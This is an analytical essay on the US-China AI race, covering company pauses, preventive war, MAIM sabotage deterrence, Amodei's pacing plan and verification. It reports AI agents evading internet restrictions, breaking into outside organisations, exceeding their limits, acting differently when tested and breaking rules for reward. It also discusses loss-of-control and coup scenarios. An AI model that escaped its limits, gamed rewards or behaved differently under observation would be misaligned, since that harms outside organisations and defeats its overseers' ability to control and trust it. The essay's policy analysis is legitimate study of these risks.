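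Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in late July, when it said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

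OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and tool use. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), though the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

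These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition forces developers to keep going. No agreement required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and each knew its rivals might continue. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and within days OpenAI announced its broadest pause yet. If OpenAI always responded to competition by taking less care, it would have rushed to release GPT-6.1.

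The pauses matter even though they were partly self-interested. A company whose agents attack other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. In Grace's analogy, the thin ice was cracking under the runners themselves, and they slowed down. The dangers that most worry safety researchers may come without such a clear warning. A model that behaves well in every test and causes harm only years later would give its developer no similar reason to stop.

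OpenAI's August pause also set the company back only slightly. If AI ability doubles every four months, losing two weeks leaves a developer about 8% less capable than it would have been. Two weeks is only about an eighth of a four-month lead over China. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Both companies also acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. More careful testing beforehand might have prevented the attacks.

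Competition seems to weaken companies' policies on dangers that are still hypothetical, but a visible failure can make them pause even with a rival close behind. Neither Anthropic's new condition, as reported, nor OpenAI's clause distinguishes Chinese competitors from American ones, so the pressure would remain if China dropped out. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 is the best sign that a company can resist that pressure, because the reported reason was a failure in internal tests, not an attack on anyone outside the company. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a company without a successful model on the market would have found it much harder to wait.

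## What are the political dangers of treating AGI as a decisive prize?

If AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country has a strong reason to build it first, and its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop that country from finishing. This is the central problem in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that under those conditions even the likely winner faces war with its rivals, loss of control over its own AI, and a concentration of power that could end its democracy.

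All three dangers depend on premise 3, that whoever builds AGI first gains lasting dominance. War also depends on part of premise 2, because China has to care who builds it first. Loss of control and concentrated power are reasons to doubt premise 5, that the winner can control what it has built and will use it well.

### War before the finish

A government that expects AGI to give a rival a decisive advantage has to act before the rival builds it, because afterwards the government will be too weak. It could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the rival would accept the loss rather than start an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this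 is weak evidence about real governments.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing to build it. The United States might hide its project, but data centres, power use and researchers' movements are hard to conceal. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary. That would require a close race, so the United States would not have the large lead that Leopold Aschenbrenner wants it to use for safety work.

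China keeps up if its spies can steal American research, but security tight enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack. That security would also mean gathering the project in a few places, making it an easier target.

Real governments are less clear-sighted than this argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about safety but also less likely to start a war over it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival for something as harmless-looking as training a model. But they think either country might attack if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

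### Losing control of the winning system

An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power could also overpower the country that built it. Whether it would try depends partly on whether its makers can get it to pursue the goals they intend, a problem called alignment. Training rewards a model for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently because of them. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI agents knowingly breaking rules to get a reward.

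Katzke and Futerman argue that if premise 3 is true, a loss of control would be both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely. It would be worse because the system would be stronger than any army. It would be more likely because a country could probably pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to check whether safeguards for one system still worked on a far more capable one.

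The claim about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood is less certain, because fast progress makes safety work harder without guaranteeing that it will fail. Still, fast progress gives less reason to hope that the winner can solve any remaining safety problems after pulling ahead.

A government could accept all this and still race. In an example from the same paper, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also think that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build superintelligence.

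Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. The 10% risk in the example is over 30,000 times as high. The decision also depends on the 20%, which is a guess about China. If American leaders lowered their guess to 5%, by the same reasoning they would decide not to build.

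Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, the payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. As their text describes it, a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. If mutual restraint is worth only 3 to each side, that chance has to be above one in two. The more dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back.

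### Power in the winner's own country

Even if a democracy won the race, as defenders of racing want, a company's executives, the head of a government project or a security agency would operate the winning system, not the voters. If the system could defeat foreign armies, Katzke and Futerman argue, it would give those few people the same advantage over everyone else in their own country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would do so only if its designers had made it put the law above its operators' instructions.

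James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites research on how a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project might seize power with AI systems loyal to one person. That loyalty might be hard for others to detect. A race adds to this danger because developers would build the system quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

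An AI that could do most of the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers would make a ruler much less dependent on people who could refuse to cooperate. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years without a coup. During that time the government still needed those people, because nobody can run a country with atomic bombs. The danger from AI is greatest with a single national project of the kind the U.S.-China commission recommended. If several American companies had similar systems, each could help keep the others in check.

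Defenders of the race can fairly say that power would still be safer in a country with courts and elections than under the Chinese Communist Party. But this is a much stronger reason to prefer an American victory than to race for one, because the speed and secrecy of a race would weaken the checks that make an American victory preferable.

### When belief alone is a motive to attack

A government may have reason to attack even if a decisive advantage is impossible, as long as its leaders believe a rival could gain one. Suppose everything at stake is worth 1, and a state expects a war now to leave it with half of that, minus 0.2 in losses from the fighting, for a total of 0.3. If it waits, it keeps half unless its rival gains total dominance and takes everything. If the state thinks dominance is 20% likely, waiting is worth 0.4, so it stays at peace. At 40%, waiting is worth 0.3, the same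 as war, and at any higher probability the state prefers to fight.

In this example the threshold is twice the cost of war. Nuclear weapons might raise the cost to 0.45 and the threshold to 90%. If war would cost more than half of what is at stake, no level of fear would justify starting one. But a successful cyberattack that cost only 0.05 would be worth launching once dominance seemed more than 10% likely. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage open war much more than sabotage, though a state can't be sure that sabotage won't lead to war.

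The calculation assumes that an attack would remove the danger and that the rival would otherwise use its dominance to take everything. An attack that only delayed the rival by a few months would be worth less. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a foreign government may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If the government thinks each of these is 70% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is about 34%, which is below the 40% threshold. Washington might therefore prevent a war even if it only partly eased China's fears.

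Reassurance is still difficult because a promise that binds the United States today might not bind it after AI has made it far more powerful, and the officials who made the promise might have left by then. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. History gives some support to those who think it unlikely. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

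Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a calculation to go wrong, since it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. Taking Taiwan wouldn't disable chips already running in Texas, so it makes more sense as a way to slow the United States over several years than to stop a project months from finishing.

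### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Much of this fear comes from the idea that AI could make a country's nuclear weapons useless. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, for example, that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat any such attempt.

Some of these countermeasures are simple. A country worried about its submarines could put them in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels can't follow. If its enemy had a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's ports. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer, however intelligent its software. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it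 very dangerous to invade.

Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A government fighting for its survival may bid higher than a much stronger opponent. This is a serious problem for premise 3, because even an enormous lead in AI might not let the United States dictate terms to China.

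However, some countermeasures would make war more likely. Bombs hidden in foreign ports could go off by accident. A government that feared losing contact with its missiles might automate the decision to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

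Contributors to the same collection disagree about whether speed would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government that expects a decisive prize has a strong incentive to keep its work secret.

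### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could help keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

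The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil the training data or the model. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already the default because AI projects are hard to protect. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

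To prevent a wider war, the three men want governments to agree on what each step means and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that could distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs chatbots. The plan is attractive partly because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It also gives a state a reason to be careful, since others might sabotage any project they thought was about to get out of control.

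But a failed training run is much harder to interpret than a nuclear explosion. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. It also weakens the deterrent, because a state that blames a software bug won't learn that its rival is willing to attack. The line that a project must not cross is also unclear. OpenAI trains ever more capable models to sell to customers, and China could see a training run as either ordinary business or a bid for dominance.

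Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM could become more dangerous over time. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Governments would then have to choose between tolerating a project they feared and starting a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of threatened sabotage may come about by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. The precedents it cites are American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All were attempts to stop a country from getting the bomb, and North Korea got it anyway. None shows two nuclear powers deterring each other this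 way for years. MAIM may accurately describe what frightened governments would do, but so far there is little reason to expect it to keep the peace.

### Can race talk create the race?

AI is especially prone to the security dilemma because a data centre looks much the same whether its owner wants to sell software or dominate other countries. Foreign governments therefore have to judge American intentions partly by what American leaders say. When the White House announces a race for global dominance, a Chinese official might recommend a crash programme as a precaution. American officials could then cite that programme as proof that the race had been real from the start.

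The Cairo Review essay calls the AGI arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Triolo notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 Amodei was calling for democracies to stay ahead. As his case shows, someone can come to support a race he once feared, though that doesn't mean Amodei was wrong to change his mind.

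The best-documented case of one country's words alarming the other is the American reaction to Beijing's 2017 AI plan. Evidence of American words changing Chinese behaviour is harder to find. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. This suggests that Chinese analysts may see a private American project as a government one, whatever the company says. But the researchers were reacting to what the technology could do, not to talk of a race.

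American actions have clearly affected China. Export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. American speeches may have made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules, but the evidence for this is one complaint, from the conference participant in Shanghai. China's 2026 Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI after more than a year of American talk about an AGI Manhattan Project. But the plan's cautious wording and Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips don't look like the response of a government rushing to build AGI out of fear. Triolo thinks officials in Beijing know about the idea of a decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

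Rendall and colleagues also say only that American talk could provoke a race, not that it has. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing either. Better evidence of a provoked race would be Chinese planning documents that cited American statements as a reason for a new AGI programme, followed by the government moving chips to it.

### Anti-Chinese rhetoric

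Talk of an AI race can also harm people long before anyone builds AGI. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that the story of an AI arms race relies on racial ideas about China. One is the "clash of civilisations", which presents China and the West as separate cultures bound to oppose each other and so makes cooperation seem hopeless. Another is the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of Asian people as inherently threatening, which McInerney connects to modern anxieties about Asian technology.

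An essay published by the AI Now Institute similarly accuses the AI commission chaired by Eric Schmidt of treating a conflict of civilisations as both inevitable and just. The essay does agree that the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression is an urgent concern.

The American reaction to Japan's computer project in the 1980s partly supports McInerney's argument, because Japan was a democracy and an ally. But Americans also feared German and Soviet technology, and Japanese companies really were taking markets from American ones. Racial ideas can make people exaggerate a threat without being the reason they noticed it. A more useful test is whether a speaker is criticising something the Chinese government does or treating anyone Chinese as a danger.

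Some recent examples fail that test. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. It also describes a theory, which experts consider far-fetched, that Chinese propaganda is behind opposition to data centres. Such suspicion discourages conversations between American and Chinese scientists that might make AI safer. It could also hurt the United States in a race because, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a large share of the researchers that an American superintelligence project would need are Chinese citizens.

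### The danger of saying nothing

Defenders of racing can reply that a real rival won't go away just because Americans stop talking about it. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long governments can overlook a threat. Officials who avoided mentioning China would struggle to get money to protect AI companies from spies, and voters can't judge a threat that nobody describes. Silence might not reassure Beijing either. Chinese analysts can see American data centres and chip controls, and a government that refused to explain them might seem to be hiding something.

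This is a good argument for talking about China, but it doesn't justify every way of doing so. The belief that one side is about to gain total dominance makes war attractive. Saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" spreads that belief directly, while warning that Chinese hackers are trying to steal a particular model, or publishing an estimate of how far Chinese models lag, does little to spread it.

If American intelligence found a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, officials would need to warn the public, even though this would increase fear in both countries. But people would have less reason to believe the warning because Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that such a programme existed, and researchers later found no evidence of it.

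## Can the United States and China compete without racing?

If American and Chinese leaders stopped calling AI a race, their countries would still be rivals. Their companies would still compete for customers, and their armed forces would still prepare for war. But if the leaders thought differently about what they were competing for, they could change what they spend money on and how much risk they accept.

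### Other ways to see the competition

Horowitz and Kahn call the competition a marathon, though they mean a contest with no finish line. In such a contest, a country that falls six months behind can catch up later, so neither country has much reason to accept a 10% risk of disaster to stay in front. Both have more reason to invest in things whose benefits come slowly, such as chip factories and engineering schools.

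Scharre and Ding care more about how widely each country uses AI than about how capable its best models are. If Washington agreed, it would worry less about benchmark scores and more about delays like the one that left American forces with a 20-month-old version of Claude. Except in military AI, competing over adoption is also less dangerous, because a Chinese hospital that uses AI well does Americans no harm.

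Arbel and Tokson would measure leadership in AI by safety and reliability. A government could test how often models break rules or make serious mistakes, publish the results, and buy from the developers that do best. By this measure, GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly went beyond its limits in internal tests, would not have added to America's lead, however capable it was. Customers already pay for reliability but have less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, so governments would have to require developers to prevent it.

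Dario Amodei has long wanted companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to run two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

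Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says the two countries need to "win the AI future" rather than win a race. In his 2025 annual letter, which Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes, he doubts that superintelligence would give the United States a lasting monopoly, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. Otherwise, he thinks, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Most of this would be worth doing whether or not AGI is near. But "win the AI future" still implies a loser, and a politician could use the phrase to justify almost any policy.

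Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute says that the order in which countries got the atomic bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

The two governments could also treat AI as a danger they share. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci to The Straits Times, suggests following the example of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. Falcucci thinks countries may find it easier to agree on what they all stand to lose than on what each could gain. *Ending the AI Race* (Li, 2025) similarly offers collaboration on regulation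 as an alternative to the race story. Washington and Beijing could still compete under this approach, for example for customers in Brazil, while warning each other about an AI agent that had escaped.

### If the other side keeps going

The usual objection is that one country can't slow down alone. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The title of Leavy's (2026) UnHerd article, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same objection. Many people who want a slowdown accept the point. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education and is very critical of the race narrative, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

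The objection is much weaker against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety advocates have asked for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. An opinion piece, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, a fivefold advantage. If safety rules reduced US capacity by 2%, the United States would still have 4.9 times as much as China. The blog also points out that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too.

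More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar position in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. Willison counted 1,324 signatories in all, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the world lacks those tools (Fortune, 2026) and that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

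The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes its argument as the claim that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same way. The letter is easy to sign because nobody has to give anything up. It is also hard to dismiss as a concession to China, because a government can develop the means to slow AI research without using them.

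### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies now had to slow down. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them if they have time.

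Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

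His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of continuing access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Banks already work with government supervisors in their offices. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
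3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had moved on to proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

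Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was leading the field and preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay, and a common speed limit might benefit the company in front. The second essay partly answers this objection, because a law would bind Anthropic too, but Amodei would still have a large say in what the law required.

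### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and cuts its pace in half while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts eight months. American developers make four months' worth of progress in those eight months, which gives safety researchers four extra months. Stopping completely for four months would give them the same amount. However the United States spreads out the slowdown, it can gain no more time than the length of its lead before China catches up.

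On some tasks the American lead in late 2025 was about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Trump claims a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which would be enough, but he does not want to give up any of it. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, which can be true only if the lead grows in the meantime or China slows down as well.

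China might slow down without agreeing to. In *America First*, mtslive speculates that if Chinese progress depends heavily on what American companies release, those companies could slow down together and stay ahead. Suppose half of China's pace comes from following American developers. If the Americans halve their pace, China's falls to three-quarters of what it was, and a four-month lead lasts 16 months, which gives safety researchers eight months more than if China hadn't slowed down. Nobody knows the true proportion, though it would be very useful to measure, and mtslive admits that the idea has little evidence behind it.

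Amodei prefers to enlarge America's lead. He wants Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants better protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose extending the lead, to gain time and strengthen America's negotiating position. They are less sure than Amodei that slowing down would do more good than harm.

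Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, but he thinks a swarm of agents could threaten the internet in six to 12 months. Chip controls may help with later dangers, but American companies would have to use the lead they already have to deal with the ones he considers most urgent.

### "Lead in what?"

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether a Chinese lead in AI would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. Amodei writes that with such a lead, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls this claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and whether the other side could find a countermeasure. Even with a better model, a country would still have to mine the minerals for the drones, build them and move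 them to the battlefield.

He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the Chinese government would control its AI well enough to conquer people with it.

Amodei has a partial answer. He expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and says that China could dominate democracies if it avoided those risks. But an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be dangerous even if an American company had a better one. That is a reason to make Chinese developers more careful, which an American lead wouldn't obviously do. His contrast between risky Chinese projects and careful American companies is also hard to defend, because an OpenAI accident prompted his essay and Anthropic's models had already broken into three organisations.

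Bauschard is right that the essay leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. His own example of a serious threat is a Chinese system whose cyberattacks Americans couldn't detect or counter. It shows that the missing steps can be supplied in at least one area, since cyberattacks need few factories. An American government would have good reason to guard against that threat, but could do so partly by improving its defences, without leading in everything.

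### Why China might not believe it

A lead makes the United States safer only if American leaders eventually use it to proceed more cautiously. A country seeking a lead for safety looks to Beijing much like one seeking domination, because either would buy all the chips it could and deny them to China. A promise to slow down later is easy to make without meaning it, and Trump has said he intends to keep the lead.

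China's response to the essay was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global cooperation on AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In another of its articles, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. His objection is fair, since Amodei is asking China to accept a permanent disadvantage before the talks begin, although state media would probably have criticised any American plan that included chip controls.

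Chinese commentators don't necessarily want the competition to end. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in a state magazine, accepts that American concerns reflect "a real technological rivalry". It argues that restrictions and acceleration on one side encourage the same on the other, and that regular talks could keep this cycle under control.

The United States could make its intentions more believable by slowing AI development in ways China can observe. Evaluators embedded in AI companies might help if they published their findings, because a foreign government could then check whether a company had delayed a model. But Chinese officials have little reason to trust evaluators that American companies invited in. Washington could also offer to relax some chip controls in return for verified restraint. Amodei wants to keep the controls during talks,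 which preserves America's leverage but gives China less to gain from an agreement.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September, Trump described calls for an AI slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Less than two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue."

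Both governments announced these steps but emphasised different things. In the Chinese account, the leaders said the two countries should use their strengths together "rather than guard against each other". Trump told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up." The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

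The White House promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, while CBS News described a dialogue specifically on AI. Trump and Xi did meet on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. They came away with different accounts:

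| Source of the account | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control |
| Trump, to NBC | Both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but did not define them |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to CNBC | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously |

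Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. China's Foreign Ministry said that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation that would control or stifle AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) is the source for the NBC interview, but its headline makes the agreement sound firmer than Trump's own words do.

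If Bessent's account is right, the military agreement is the most important result of the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports it as settled, but Bessent is its only source. The agreement would extend an understanding from November 2024, when the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That understanding lasted through a change of president and a trade war, so narrow agreements between these rivals are possible, but it did not require either side to build AI more slowly.

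The chip dispute remained unresolved. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What a slowdown would have to verify

An agreement to slow down would be much harder to check than a hotline. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty that had no way to catch cheating. To check a slowdown, each government would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and what they were being used for.

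Counting chips is probably the easiest part, because few factories can make the best ones. American export rules already make suppliers pay attention to where those chips go. But any official count would miss smuggled chips and chips that Huawei made and didn't declare. China would also want to count American chips, and the export rules don't help it do that.

Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the machines inside are doing. By contrast, the treaty limits negotiated in the 1970s applied to missile silos, which satellites could find.

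To check a training run, inspectors would need access to a company's records or machines, and what they learned might be enough to copy the run. In principle, a tamper-proof device could report how much computation a data centre had done without revealing the model. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on verification technology that countries could use without trusting each other. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for much the same thing, which suggests that its signatories, the people closest to the technology, don't think it is ready.

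A limit on computing power would also become weaker as algorithms improved. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, negotiators would have to halve the limit every year to keep models at the same level. Automated research is even harder to limit, because thousands of agents running experiments can look like thousands of agents working for customers. Amodei's speed limit would probably require people inside the company who could see what the agents were working on. Neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

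Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the United States is four months ahead when both countries stop, and one secretly carries on at full speed for three months before the other notices. The American lead would shrink to one month if China cheated and grow to seven if the United States did. The country that is behind has more to lose from weak inspections, although American politicians worry most about Chinese cheating. The incident channel could give both governments some practice at sharing sensitive information, once they agree on what counts as an incident.
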